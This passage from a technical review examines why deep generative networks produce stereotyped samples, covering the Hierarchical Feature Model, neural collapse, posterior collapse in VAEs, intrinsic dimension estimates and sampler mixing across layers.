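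They inferred that b is below 1 in deep layers from samples that Song and colleagues had published, and did not measure it directly either. For layer 10, a direct comparison would take little computation, since the top two layers are small enough to calculate p_gen exactly, and encoding the training images gives p_data. If p_gen were more concentrated than p_data, the top RBM would be responsible for part of the stereotyping. If the two matched, the cause would have to be the small number of states or the decoder.

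## What deep representations converge to as training data broaden

Song and colleagues trained each of their networks on a single kind of image, either digits or letters. In *Absolute abstraction*, revised in March 2026, Orientale Caputo and colleagues argue that as a network learns from more and more kinds of image, p(s), the distribution over a deep layer's hidden states, approaches one particular distribution, whatever the images show. An earlier version was titled *Abstraction requires breadth*, where breadth means the diversity of the training data.

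The limiting distribution could be spread over many states or concentrated on a few. This affects how stereotyped the samples are, because the sampler can pass down less variety when the distribution is concentrated. If p(s) is the same for digits and clothing, whatever makes a sample look like a digit must come from the decoder.

### From renormalization to breadth

The argument draws on the renormalization group, a method physicists use for systems with structure at many scales, such as magnets. Each step replaces every small block of atoms with a single variable, then rescales the system to its original size. After many steps the small details are gone, and very different materials can end up with the same description. That description is a fixed point, meaning that another step leaves it unchanged.

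Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, mapped one form of the renormalization group onto stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines and suggested that deep networks may learn features in a similar way. *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) objects that the analogy is merely structural and holds for any layered probabilistic model, so it can't explain how deep networks learn.

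Orientale Caputo and colleagues think the analogy is incomplete because a transformation based on depth alone may have many fixed points, and so would not single out one universal representation. They therefore built a transformation that describes what happens as the training data broaden.

They treat each hidden unit as a feature that an object either has or lacks, ordered from the broadest, s₁, to the finest, sₙ. Their illustration is a network that represents the animals of Earth and then has to represent animals from many planets. It needs new, broader features, and to make room for them it gives up details such as the difference between whales and dolphins. The transformation has three steps:

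1. Add a new broad feature that is on for a random half of the objects, regardless of their other features. This adds exactly one bit to the resolution.
2. Repopulate the featureless state, in which every feature is off. The first step halved its probability, and this step moves a fraction α of all the probability back to it.
3. Drop the finest feature, so that the number of features is n again.

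They choose α so that the resolution H[s] is the same at the end as at the start. In one line,

p′(s₁, …, sₙ) = (1 − α) · ½ · [p(s₂, …, sₙ, 0) + p(s₂, …, sₙ, 1)] + α · δ(s)

where δ(s) is 1 for the featureless state and 0 for all others. The addition of a new feature is essential. If features only disappeared, the distribution would end up either completely random or stuck on the featureless state.

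### The Hierarchical Feature Model

The fixed point of this transformation comes from a model that Xie and Marsili (2022), in *A simple probabilistic neural network for machine understanding*, had derived by another route. They looked for a distribution with maximal relevance in which an active feature gives no information about the broader ones. The result is the Hierarchical Feature Model, or HFM:

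h(s) = exp(−g·m_s) / Z

Here m_s is the position of the finest active feature, or 0 if no feature is active, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. (Xie and Marsili used a slightly different form, in which the featureless state and the state with only the first feature are equally likely.) The single parameter g sets how quickly probability falls as states become more detailed. With three features, the model gives these probabilities:

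| Finest active feature | States | Each state, g = log 2 | Each state, g = log 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| First | 100 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Second | 010, 110 | 0.10 | 0.043 |
| Third | 001, 101, 011, 111 | 0.05 | 0.011 |

Strictly, the fixed point is the distribution of the n broadest features in an HFM that has infinitely many. For three features and g = log 4, this changes the probability of the featureless state from 0.70 to 0.672, and α is ½. The transformation leaves this probability unchanged. Removing the finest feature merges states 000 and 001, which have a combined probability of 0.6875. The new feature halves this, and the factor 1 − α halves it again, to 0.172. Adding α gives 0.672.

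Orientale Caputo and colleagues also describe the reverse process, in which a network focuses on one kind of object and learns finer details. The HFM is the exact fixed point of that process.

For a given resolution, each transformation has only one fixed point. This is a property of the three steps, which nobody has derived from the way an RBM learns. The steps describe what a network would do under ideal conditions if it kept its resolution constant while its data broadened. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks do anything similar.

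### The transition at g = log 2

From one level of detail to the next, the number of states doubles and the probability of each state is multiplied by e^(−g), so the total probability of a level changes by a factor of 2e^(−g). At g = log 2, or about 0.69, this factor is 1, so all levels from the first to the last are equally likely and the states follow Zipf's law. When g is lower, most of the probability goes to the most detailed states, and when it is higher, most goes to the least detailed ones.

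The difference is large when there are many features. With 100 features and g = log 2, the featureless state has a probability of 0.02 and the resolution is about 55 bits. With g = log 4, the featureless state has a probability of 0.67, the resolution is 1.9 bits, and eight of the 2^100 states share 96% of the probability. In the limit of infinitely many features, this change becomes a phase transition at g = log 2. Above log 2, the resolution stays finite however many features there are, while below it the resolution grows in proportion to their number.

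If a deep layer had this distribution with g = log 4, two thirds of its samples would start from the same hidden state, and five sixths would start from that state or one other. Unless the decoder could turn one state into many different images, most of the generated images would be near copies of two prototypes. This prediction about the images is an inference from the model, since Orientale Caputo and colleagues did not measure how the variety of generated images changes with g.

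Xie and Marsili came closest to testing it. They fixed p(s) to be the HFM and trained only the decoder, on digits reduced to 12 by 12 black and white pixels. They expected poor samples when g was below log 2, because how often each hidden state was used for the digits was far from p(s). They expected better samples above log 2, where the two matched closely, and concluded that the best value of g is near log 2. However, a close match doesn't guarantee variety, since a network that used a single state for everything would match perfectly. The sample images they show all come from models with g = log 2, so the images can't be used to compare different values of g.

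The transition is also blurred in small layers. With n features, the change from one regime to the other spreads over a range of g roughly 1/n wide, so in a layer of 10 units, a fitted g slightly above log 2 is only weak evidence of which regime the layer is in.

### Deep belief networks on broader data

Orientale Caputo and colleagues trained their DBN in stages on increasingly broad data, starting each stage from the weights it had already learned. In one series, the first stage used 60,000 shifted and rotated versions of handwritten 2s, and the second used all ten digits. Pictures of clothing came next, then letters in three groups, and finally CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs that they converted to black and white. The first two datasets are the same size, so they differ in breadth but not in amount of data.

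After each stage, they sampled 100,000 hidden states from each of layers 5 to 9, which have between 30 and 10 units. For each layer, they then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence per unit between these samples and the best-fitting HFM.

This distance generally fell with both depth and breadth. At a given depth, however, it fell at first as the data broadened and later rose again, so the broadest data did not give the closest match. The approach to the HFM was smoother after 100,000 epochs per stage than after 10,000. It was also smoother when each new set of images resembled the earlier ones, as when letters followed digits directly.

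In the only series for which it is reported, the fitted g fell as the training data broadened. A lower g spreads the probability over more states, so samples from the deep layers should become more varied. This result is evidence against any simple claim that more abstract representations produce more stereotyped samples. It also departs from the theory, which assumes that the resolution stays constant as the data broaden.

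Some networks went the opposite way. Their representations collapsed onto one or two states when Orientale Caputo and colleagues extended the training to a million epochs, so the sampler could supply almost no variety. This is more extreme than neural collapse in classifiers, where each class keeps a separate point. The researchers don't report what the collapsed networks generated.

A representation also collapsed when CIFAR-10 was added last to a series that had introduced the digits in five groups. Orientale Caputo and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but long training may have contributed. Each stage lasted about 100,000 epochs. CIFAR-10 was apparently the tenth stage, after five groups of digits, three of letters and one of clothing, so the total would be about a million epochs. The series in which the representation did not collapse after CIFAR-10 was added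 had only seven stages.

These collapses also show that a small distance from the HFM can mean either a well-organized representation or a collapsed one. As g grows without limit, the HFM puts all its probability on the featureless state, so a layer that has collapsed onto a single state fits the model perfectly. Only the fitted g distinguishes the two cases.

### How much the fitting procedure explains

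Before measuring the distance between the samples and the HFM, Orientale Caputo and colleagues relabeled the 0s and 1s so that the most common state became the featureless one. The HFM's features have a natural order but a network's hidden units don't, so they then searched for the ordering of the units that brought the samples closest to the model, swapping two units at a time until no swap helped. Ten units have 3.6 million possible orderings, and 30 have about 10^32, which is too many to check one by one.

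Some search over orderings is necessary, but choosing the best of millions makes any distribution look more like an HFM than it would with a fixed ordering. A natural control would be to apply the same search to untrained networks, or to artificial distributions with the same resolution, but the paper reports no such control. The search can't easily explain the effect of broader training data, though, because a given layer has the same number of orderings whatever data the network was trained on.

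The effect of depth is harder to interpret. Layer 5 has about a billion possible states, and 100,000 samples can include only a tiny fraction of them. This tends to make the estimated entropy too low and the estimated distance too high, with the largest errors in wide layers. Part of the fall in distance from layer 5 to layer 9 could therefore be due to estimation error. Orientale Caputo and colleagues left out the first four layers because they couldn't estimate p(s) reliably there.

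Earlier work on the same network has a similar problem. In a thesis, Orientale Caputo fitted g to every layer of a network trained on digits and reported that it came closer to log 2 with depth. But the gap was expressed as a multiple of the statistical uncertainty in g, which is nearly a hundred times smaller for layer 1, with 500 units, than for layer 10, with 5, so the same gap would look nearly a hundred times larger in layer 1. A more convincing comparison in the thesis is of how often each unit was on, which the HFM predicted poorly in the first two layers and better in the last two.

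In an early test of breadth, Orientale Caputo and Marsili (2024), in *Statistical signatures of abstraction in deep neural networks*, compared networks trained separately on narrower and broader data. The hidden states of a network trained on all digits were closer to the HFM than those of a network trained only on altered 2s. Those of a network trained on both digits and letters were clearly closer still, but only in the deepest layers.

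### Autoencoders with a fixed bottleneck

Orientale Caputo and colleagues then studied autoencoders, which compress an image into a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. They kept the middle layer at 12 units and varied the number of hidden layers on each side of it from one to seven. This let them separate the effects of depth and width at the layer they measured, which they could not do with the DBN. They also trained each autoencoder from scratch on its own dataset, so the ones trained on broader data had not gone through extra rounds of earlier training.

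The units of the middle layer take values between 0 and 1. The researchers treated these values as probabilities and drew ten binary states for each image. This time they measured the distance to the exact fixed point, the version with infinitely many features. This distance fell as the networks became deeper and as the data expanded from 2s to altered 2s, then to all digits, then to letters, and finally to letters with clothing.

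As the networks got deeper and the training data broader, the fitted g came close to log 2, where the exact fixed point is a uniform distribution over the 4,096 states of the middle layer. Fitting the ordinary HFM instead gave values between 0.15 and 0.5, well below the transition, for networks with at least four hidden layers. Despite this difference, both fits describe a layer that spreads its images over many states.

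The distribution was still not uniform. In a network with six hidden layers trained on letters and clothing, the ten most frequent states were also the ten most probable states of the fixed point. The first match is automatic because the researchers relabeled the most common state as the featureless one, and their choice of ordering helps produce the others. Even so, the match suggests that the layer has some of the hierarchy the model predicts.

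An ordinary autoencoder has no built-in distribution for drawing new hidden states, so these experiments show how it encodes images but not how varied its samples would be. The datasets are also all narrow by current standards. Their digits, letters and clothing are small, centered shapes on a plain background, and the autoencoders were given no photographs. Orientale Caputo and colleagues describe the range of breadth as rather limited.

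### Where the information about the data is stored

If p(s) becomes the same distribution for all data, it contains no information about what the network has learned to generate. Orientale Caputo and colleagues conclude that everything specific to the data is in the decoder, p(x|s), which includes the weights of all the layers below. An individual hidden state can still identify an image. State 010 might stand for round digits in one network and for trousers in another, but it would have the same probability in both. In practice, p(s) would still depend on the data in at least one way, since the fitted g varies with their breadth.

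Xie and Marsili illustrated how networks can share p(s) by training one decoder on digits and another on answers to a 50-question personality test, using the same HFM for both. They could then encode a digit with the first network and pass its hidden state to the second network's decoder. The states for the digit 7 produced above-average neuroticism scores, though they drew no conclusion about the digit from this. Hidden states can be passed between the networks in this way because the shared distribution does not specify what its features represent.

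In that case they had imposed p(s) in advance. The evidence that a deep layer learns such an arrangement by itself is less direct. Orientale Caputo and Marsili cite the larger changes in deep weights when a DBN switches to a new dataset, which we would expect if those weights held the data-specific information. But changing the first layer also changes the second layer's training data, and such changes can accumulate with depth even if p(s) never becomes universal.

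An ordinary RBM works differently. Xie and Marsili trained one with 100 hidden units on digits, gave it handwritten letters, and found the most likely hidden state for each letter. The decoder reproduced the letters reasonably well from these states, although the network had been trained only on digits. But the model typically assigned these states a probability p(s) about 10^52 times lower than the states it used for digits. The decoder could draw letters, but p(s) restricted the network's output to digits. A narrow set of samples from such a network is therefore weak evidence of what its decoder could draw.

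A direct test for deep layers would be to draw hidden states from the fitted HFM, restore the original order and labels of the units, and pass the states to the trained decoder. If the images were as varied and recognizable as those from the network's own p(s), the HFM would contain everything the decoder needs from that distribution. If they were worse, p(s) would contain information about the data that the HFM leaves out. Orientale Caputo and colleagues compared the two distributions only by their divergence and did not report generating images from the fitted model.

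## Collapse of different examples onto the same representation

After very long training, some of Orientale Caputo and colleagues' networks used only one or two hidden states. Researchers have studied two other kinds of collapse much more closely. In neural collapse, an image classifier maps all the training images of a class to almost the same point in its last hidden layer, so a decoder attached to that layer would receive nearly the same input for all of those images. In posterior collapse, which occurs in variational autoencoders (VAEs), the hidden state becomes independent of the image. The outputs can still vary, but the hidden state no longer affects them.

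Neither is the same as model collapse, in which generative models deteriorate because they train on generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes model collapse from neural collapse, which is often beneficial.

### Neural collapse in classifiers

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers h, its features. The classifier then computes a score w_c·h + b_c for each class c and picks the class with the highest score. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) examined how the features change when training continues after the network labels almost every training image correctly.

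Let μ_c be the mean of the features of class c, and μ_G the mean over all classes. Two covariance matrices describe how the features are spread:

Σ_W = average over all images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

The within-class covariance Σ_W measures how far image features lie from their own class mean, and the between-class covariance Σ_B measures how far the class means lie from each other. When the classes are the same size, the two add up to the total covariance, which is the law of total variance again, applied to features instead of images.

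Papyan and colleagues found that four things happen as training continues:

1. Σ_W shrinks towards zero, so the images of each class gather at their class mean.
2. The class means become equally distant from μ_G and spread out at equal angles, as wide as possible. The cosine of the angle is −1/(C − 1) for C classes, which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
3. The weights w_c line up with the class means.
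4. The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

They trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven sets of images, including handwritten digits and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each combination of design and dataset, they analyzed the network with the best final test accuracy. In these networks, within-class covariance kept falling relative to between-class covariance long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images.

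### Why the loss favors collapse

These classifiers minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, an image's loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. Suppose two images of the same class have margins of 1 and 3. Their losses are 0.313 and 0.049, which average 0.181. If both images' representations moved to their midpoint, each image would have a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127.

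The same holds for any number of classes, because the scores are linear in h and the loss is convex in the scores. If the weights w_c stay fixed, replacing each image's h with its class mean never raises the average loss. The loss also never reaches zero, so pushing the class means further apart can always lower it.

This argument assumes that each image's features can take any values, but a real network has to compute them from the pixels. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) dropped this assumption for a three-layer network and proved that the within-class variation must be close to zero whenever the loss and its gradient are both small. Papyan and colleagues assumed without proof that the variation shrinks, and showed that the other three properties then follow. For example, when a little random scatter remains around each class mean, equally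 spaced means give the fewest errors.

The compression is probably uneven within a class. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) showed mathematically in *Category learning in deep neural networks* that learning to classify well stretches the representation near the boundaries between classes and compresses it elsewhere, and they illustrated this with networks trained on handwritten digits. Two clear 4s with different slants should therefore end up close together, while a small change to a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 should still move it noticeably. A generator working from such a layer would first lose the differences between clear examples of the same digit.

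### One image per class

Suppose we attach a decoder to a fully collapsed layer and draw hidden states from the class of 3s. Every draw is the class mean μ_3, so a deterministic decoder produces the same image of a 3 every time. With ten classes, it can produce only ten images. The images still differ between classes, but they vary within a class only if the decoder adds randomness of its own.

Real networks only approach complete collapse, and a decoder could use whatever variation remains. If the scatter within a class is 1% of the distance between classes, the decoder can multiply it by a hundred.

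This helps only if the remaining scatter reflects real differences between images. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They merged its ten classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five merged labels until the features appeared to have collapsed. A clustering algorithm could still recover the original ten classes from the features.

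A theory of simpler networks suggests how such detail can survive. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied a network whose hidden layer is a linear function of the input. Let λ be the strength of one pattern of variation in the hidden layer, a its strength in the inputs, b its strength in the training targets, and γ a constant. Then λ changes during training at the rate

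dλ/dt = 2γ·λ·a·b / (1 + γλ)²

When the targets are class labels, all images of a class have the same target, so b is zero for any pattern of variation within classes. This variation therefore stays constant while the differences between classes grow, so it shrinks only relative to them. The model penalizes large weights only in the output layer, but a similar penalty on the hidden layer's weights, which is common in practice, would slowly shrink any variation that the labels do not reinforce.

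In a layer of binary units, rounding to 0 or 1 can erase such small differences completely.

Collapse is also often incomplete. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that features collapsed on the training images but not on new images. *The Sign Code* (2026) reports that in most of the networks it examined, the scatter within classes was larger than the scatter between them. Even so, in wide and deep networks, the pattern of positive and negative units was enough to tell the classes apart.

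*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) maps how the units' activities relate to each other, for each class and layer. Late in training, these maps became more variable within each class even as the features were collapsing. A single measure of variance can therefore miss structure that is still present, or even growing.

Neural collapse can't explain the stereotyped digits from Song and colleagues' network, because that network learned without labels. But it does show that training alone can remove within-class variety from a layer wide enough to represent it.

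### How collapse develops from layer to layer

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, looked for neural collapse throughout three networks of roughly 6, 11 and 18 layers. On most datasets, within-class variation fell steadily over the first layers and then leveled off. The angles between class means kept widening through the last layer. So the deepest layers separated the classes further but did little to make the representations of images in the same class more alike.

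CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was an exception. Training on it did not clearly reduce within-class variation in any of the networks.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, described a similar division in deeper networks. They trained a linear probe, which is a simple linear classifier, on the features of each layer. The early layers, which they call the extractor, brought the probe close to the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, the tunnel, added little accuracy but compressed the features. They counted the tunnel as starting where the probe reached 95% of the final accuracy:

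| Network | Layers | Training images | Tunnel starts at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG (convolutional) | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG (convolutional) | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| ResNet (with shortcuts between layers) | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet (with shortcuts between layers) | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 |

Adding layers to the fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor. In the VGG network, the representations of images of the same class kept getting closer together throughout the tunnel. Parker and colleagues instead saw this level off, perhaps because their networks were shallower.

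Inside the tunnel, the rank of the features, meaning the number of independent directions in which they vary appreciably, fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Ten class means already take up nine directions, which leaves almost none for differences within a class. But Masarczyk and colleagues ignored any direction with less than a thousandth of the variance of the strongest one, or about 3% of its standard deviation, so their measure could miss the kind of fine detail that survives in merged classes.

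They also measured how much usable information the tunnel removes. They trained a VGG network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which made it much worse at the first five. A new linear classifier for the first five classes was 74.4% accurate on the extractor's output but only 56.1% accurate on the tunnel's output. Guessing would give 20%. The tunnel had made differences that were irrelevant to the second round of training harder to recover, at least for a linear classifier.

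Harun, Lee and colleagues later found, in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), that the tunnel depends heavily on the training data. They trained 64 networks and used linear probes on eight other datasets to compare accuracy at the last hidden layer with accuracy at the best layer. At the last hidden layer, 39 of the networks kept, on average, less than 80% of their best accuracy, which the researchers classed as a strong tunnel, and only 4 kept at least 95%. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share kept from 64% to 78%. Training on more classes and on higher-resolution images also helped. Widely used networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no tunnel, except ResNet-50.

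This agrees with the previous section's finding that deep belief networks spread their hidden states more widely after training on broader data. In both cases, compression is strongest after training on narrow data, such as the digits in the 2017 experiment.

However, more classes don't guarantee a higher rank. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Unpacking Softmax* that classifiers can learn features whose rank is far below the number of classes. The class means don't each need a separate dimension. Ten of them can lie around a circle, which spans only two dimensions, and a linear classifier can still separate them. How far the rank falls depends partly on the size of the classifier's scores, and therefore on training settings.

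### Intrinsic dimension

Another way to measure compression is to estimate the intrinsic dimension of a layer's features, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe them. For example, points along a curved line in a room have an intrinsic dimension of one, although the room has three dimensions.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each point and its two nearest neighbors. In d dimensions, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a value m with probability m^(−d). The typical (median) ratio is therefore 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. Given N points, the best estimate is

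d = N / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

They applied this to 14 image classifiers, using 500 images from each of seven ImageNet categories. Within a category, the estimated dimension rose and then fell across the layers. In most networks it peaked at 100 to 120, about 20% to 40% of the way through. With images from all categories together, the last hidden layer had a dimension of only about 12 to 25, although it had between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer made fewer errors on new images.

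Depth alone did not cause the fall, since the dimension hardly changed from layer to layer in a network with random weights. When the researchers shuffled the labels of handwritten digits, so that a network had to memorize each image separately, the dimension rose sharply in the second half of the network. Deep layers apparently compress images when the labels group similar ones together.

The initial rise in estimated intrinsic dimension is harder to interpret. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that a layer can't increase the true intrinsic dimension if it can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, which holds for nearly all standard layers. The usual estimates rise anyway, even within a single class, so they are not tracking the true dimension.

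Ansuini and colleagues had already shown how an estimate of dimension can mislead. They added a random amount of brightness to each digit image, which stretched the data along one direction and lowered the estimate for the input from about 13 to 3. In a network trained on these images, the estimate initially rose with depth, which it had not done with the original digits. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives a similar explanation, and finds that dimension falls steadily with depth on artificial data.

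Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting the curves as a measure of how evenly the variance is spread across directions. A separate, entropy-based measure of this spread also rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. The fall in deep layers thus appears to be a real narrowing, although the estimates don't give the true number of coordinates.

Even a correct dimension would be little guide to how stereotyped the outputs are. Twelve coordinates with ten distinguishable values each allow a trillion different states. The estimate also uses only ratios of distances, so it stays the same if a class shrinks to a thousandth of its size. A class could therefore be close to complete neural collapse and still have a dimension of 20.

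### Posterior collapse in variational autoencoders

A VAE's hidden state usually has the symbol z instead of s and the name "latent variable", so its decoder is p(x|z). For each image x, the encoder gives a distribution q(z|x) over hidden states, while p(z) is the fixed distribution from which the VAE draws z to generate new images. Training maximizes

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where the average E is over states drawn from q(z|x). The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from its hidden state. The second subtracts a cost, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the image's distribution of states and p(z). Averaged over the data, this cost is at least as large as the information that z contains about x.

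Posterior collapse means that q(z|x) = p(z) for every image x. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then zero, but z contains no information about the image. The decoder then does best by ignoring z, because the average of log p(x|z) over values of z drawn from p(z) can't exceed the log of the average of p(x|z), and the two are equal only if p(x|z) is the same for every z.

Collapse can be the best solution when the decoder doesn't need z. For example, some decoders draw an image one pixel at a time and base each pixel on the ones before it. If such a decoder can reproduce the data distribution without z, putting information in z adds a penalty to the loss without improving the model's fit to the data.

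Collapse can also happen with a simple decoder if z would explain too little of the variation in the data. Suppose the data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance v, z follows a standard normal distribution, and the decoder outputs wz plus noise of variance 1. The outputs then have variance w² + 1. If v is 4, the best choice is w² = 3, which matches the data's variance. If v is 0.5, the noise alone varies more than the data, so the best choice is w = 0. The decoder then ignores z, and the best encoder returns the same distribution, p(z), for every input.

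The deepest latent variables are the most exposed when a VAE has several layers of them. With two layers, generation starts with z₂, which determines the distribution of z₁, which in turn determines the distribution of the image. If the encoder computes the two separately from the image, training maximizes

E[log p(x|z₁)] − E[KL(q(z₁|x) ‖ p(z₁|z₂))] − KL(q(z₂|x) ‖ p(z₂))

The deeper variable z₂ does not appear in the reconstruction term, so it can help only by predicting z₁. Using it is worthwhile only if this lowers the second term by more than it raises the third. If a fixed bell curve already describes z₁ well, using z₂ brings no benefit.

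Early training can make this worse. At first, z₁ may contain little information about the image, so there is little for z₂ to predict, but the penalty on z₂ applies from the start. Training can therefore push q(z₂|x) to p(z₂) before z₁ becomes informative. With more layers, the same problem arises at each added layer, and a variable can influence the image only through all the layers below it.

Once z₂ has collapsed and the layer below does not depend on it, drawing a new z₂ does not change the distribution of images. The images can still vary as much as the training data, because z₁ and the decoder supply the variety. But if the only latent variable collapses and the decoder draws each pixel independently, the output is the average training image with random speckle.

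Generating many images from one fixed deep state can distinguish the two kinds of collapse. After complete posterior collapse, the images vary as much as they would if a new state were drawn for each one. After neural collapse, a deterministic decoder gives the same image every time. Another state from the same class gives nearly the same image, while a state from a different class gives a different image.

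## Whether sampling moves freely or gets stuck in deep layers

In most experiments, sampling chains that run in deep layers move between kinds of image more easily than chains that run near the pixels. This is evidence against the explanation that samples are stereotyped because chains get stuck more often in deep layers, which could happen even if the layer itself had lost no information.

### Why a chain gets stuck

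Roussel, Cocco and Monasson (2021), in *Barriers and Dynamical Paths in Alternating Gibbs Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, calculated how long Gibbs sampling takes to cross from one kind of output to another. Their simplest model has N visible units, each +1 or −1, and a single hidden unit connected equally to all of them. When the connection strength, measured by w², is above 1, the model has two kinds of typical output, one with most units at +1 and one with most at −1.

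Let m be the average value of the visible units. The free energy per unit is

f(m) = −w²m²/2 − S(m)

where S(m) is the entropy per unit, which measures how many settings have the average m. Low free energy means high probability. The function has two equal minima, at m* and −m*, with a barrier between them at m = 0. To cross it, the chain must pass through improbable settings that are half +1 and half −1, which takes a time of roughly

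τ ~ exp(N · [f(0) − f(m*)])

With w² = 1.21, the barrier is about 0.026 per unit. This multiplies the crossing time by only 14 for 100 units, but by about 900 million for 784 units, the number of pixels in a digit image.

Roussel and colleagues found that, in large networks, Gibbs sampling faces the same barrier as a sampler that changes one pixel at a time, even though Gibbs sampling redraws a whole layer at once. This is because the hidden unit takes its value from the current visible units and then tends to reproduce them.

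They saw the same behavior in an RBM trained only on handwritten 0s and 1s. The chain produced good, varied examples of one digit but never reached the other, because too many hidden units would have had to flip together. RBMs trained on all ten digits can get from 0 to 1, since the other digits provide intermediate steps. A stuck chain loses variety between classes but keeps it within a class, while a layer that generates one prototype of each digit loses the variety within each class.

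The barrier also depends on what the hidden units represent. Roussel and colleagues trained RBMs on small images that contained either vertical bars or horizontal stripes, and added sampling steps that flip individual hidden units. When a penalty on the weights made each hidden unit represent one bar or stripe, these steps easily switched bars and stripes on and off. Without the penalty, each unit represented several bars or stripes, and the extra steps did not help.

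### The mixing experiments of 2012

In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, Bengio, Mesnil, Dauphin and Rifai had already suggested that deep layers learn convenient features of this kind. They proposed three hypotheses:

1. Chains can mix faster in the deeper layers of a well-trained network.
2. Part of the reason is disentangling, meaning that deeper layers represent separate causes of variation, such as the identity of an object and its lighting, with separate features.
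3. Disentangling works partly by unfolding and expanding the data. The curved regions where images lie become flatter, and likely images take up a larger share of the layer's space.

Their main example is a "reverse video bit", a hidden unit that swaps black and white. In pixel space, an image and its negative are far apart, with almost no plausible images between them, so a chain would have to change nearly every pixel at once. In a layer with this unit, the chain only has to flip one bit. A unit that represents an object's class would make moving between classes equally easy.

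The experiments testing these ideas used MNIST digits and the Toronto Face Database, and all the networks had two hidden layers. The DBNs had 1,024 units in each layer for digits, and 512 and 1,024 units for faces. The contractive autoencoders had 1,000 units in each layer. A contractive autoencoder is trained with a penalty that makes its hidden state insensitive to small changes in the image, and it generates images by alternately reconstructing an image and adding noise.

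The evidence about mixing on digits is visual. In a row of 25 successive samples, the first-layer chain stayed on the same image, while the second-layer chain moved between digits. On faces, Bengio and colleagues counted how many classes a chain visited in a fixed number of samples (10 or 20 for the autoencoder, 100 for the DBN). Second-layer chains visited more classes in both kinds of network.

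To measure sample quality, they generated 10,000 images from each layer, placed a small bell curve around each one, and calculated the log-likelihood of real test images under the resulting distribution. Higher values are better:

| Network and data | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| DBN, digits | −244 | 138 |
| Contractive autoencoder, digits | 68 | 121 |
| DBN, faces | 604 | 1,909 |
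| Contractive autoencoder, faces | 592 | 2,110 |

The score drops if the samples miss whole classes, so a stuck chain in the first layer could explain part of the difference. The score is worse at detecting stereotyped samples. If real 3s have a total pixel variance of V, their average squared distance is V from the mean 3 and 2V from each other. A prototype is therefore closer to most test images than a typical real digit is. A large, varied set of samples can still score higher, because some samples will be very close to any given test image, but a good score doesn't guarantee variety within a class.

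To test the third hypothesis, they decoded the midpoint between the hidden states of two similar images and scored the result. Midpoints between an image and a distant neighbor gave more plausible images in deeper layers. In pixel space, one such midpoint was a face with two overlapping mouths, while the second-layer midpoint had only one mouth. Adding random noise to a deep hidden state also damaged the image less than adding it nearer the pixels.

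These results support the idea that plausible images take up more of the deep layer's space, but those images need not differ much from each other. If the decoder turned a large region of hidden states into the same typical 3, every midpoint and every noisy state in that region would also give a good 3. In deeper layers, the images decoded from midpoints between different classes almost jumped from one class to the other, which is compatible with a few large regions of this kind.

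Bengio and colleagues also considered whether classes might mix more easily because the layer doesn't distinguish them well. Classification error on digits fell from 1.62% with the DBN's first layer to 1.33% when they added the second. But the classifier also received the raw pixels and the first layer, so this doesn't show how much class information the second layer retained by itself.

### Using deep layers to help shallow ones

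If deep layers mix easily, they could help a chain near the pixels escape a region where it is stuck. The idea builds on parallel tempering, which runs several copies of a model at once and occasionally swaps their states. In the "hotter" copies, the probabilities are closer to uniform, so the barriers between regions are lower. The swaps let the coldest copy, which is the original model, reach regions that its own chain would rarely find.

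*Deep Tempering*, by Desjardins and colleagues, replaces the hotter copies with deeper RBMs. The hidden layer of one RBM is the same size as the visible layer of the next, so the two can exchange states. If the lower RBM has hidden state h and the upper one has visible state v, they swap with probability

min(1, p_lower(v) · p_upper(h) / [p_lower(h) · p_upper(v)])

For example, if the upper RBM assigns the two states equal probability but the lower one assigns v half the probability of h, the swap happens half the time.

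This rule leaves the lower RBM's distribution unchanged, so the upper RBM speeds up the chain without changing how often each kind of image should appear. In a DBN, the top RBM sets those frequencies, and its states go straight down to the pixels. A deep layer that works well for tempering therefore won't necessarily generate varied images in a DBN.

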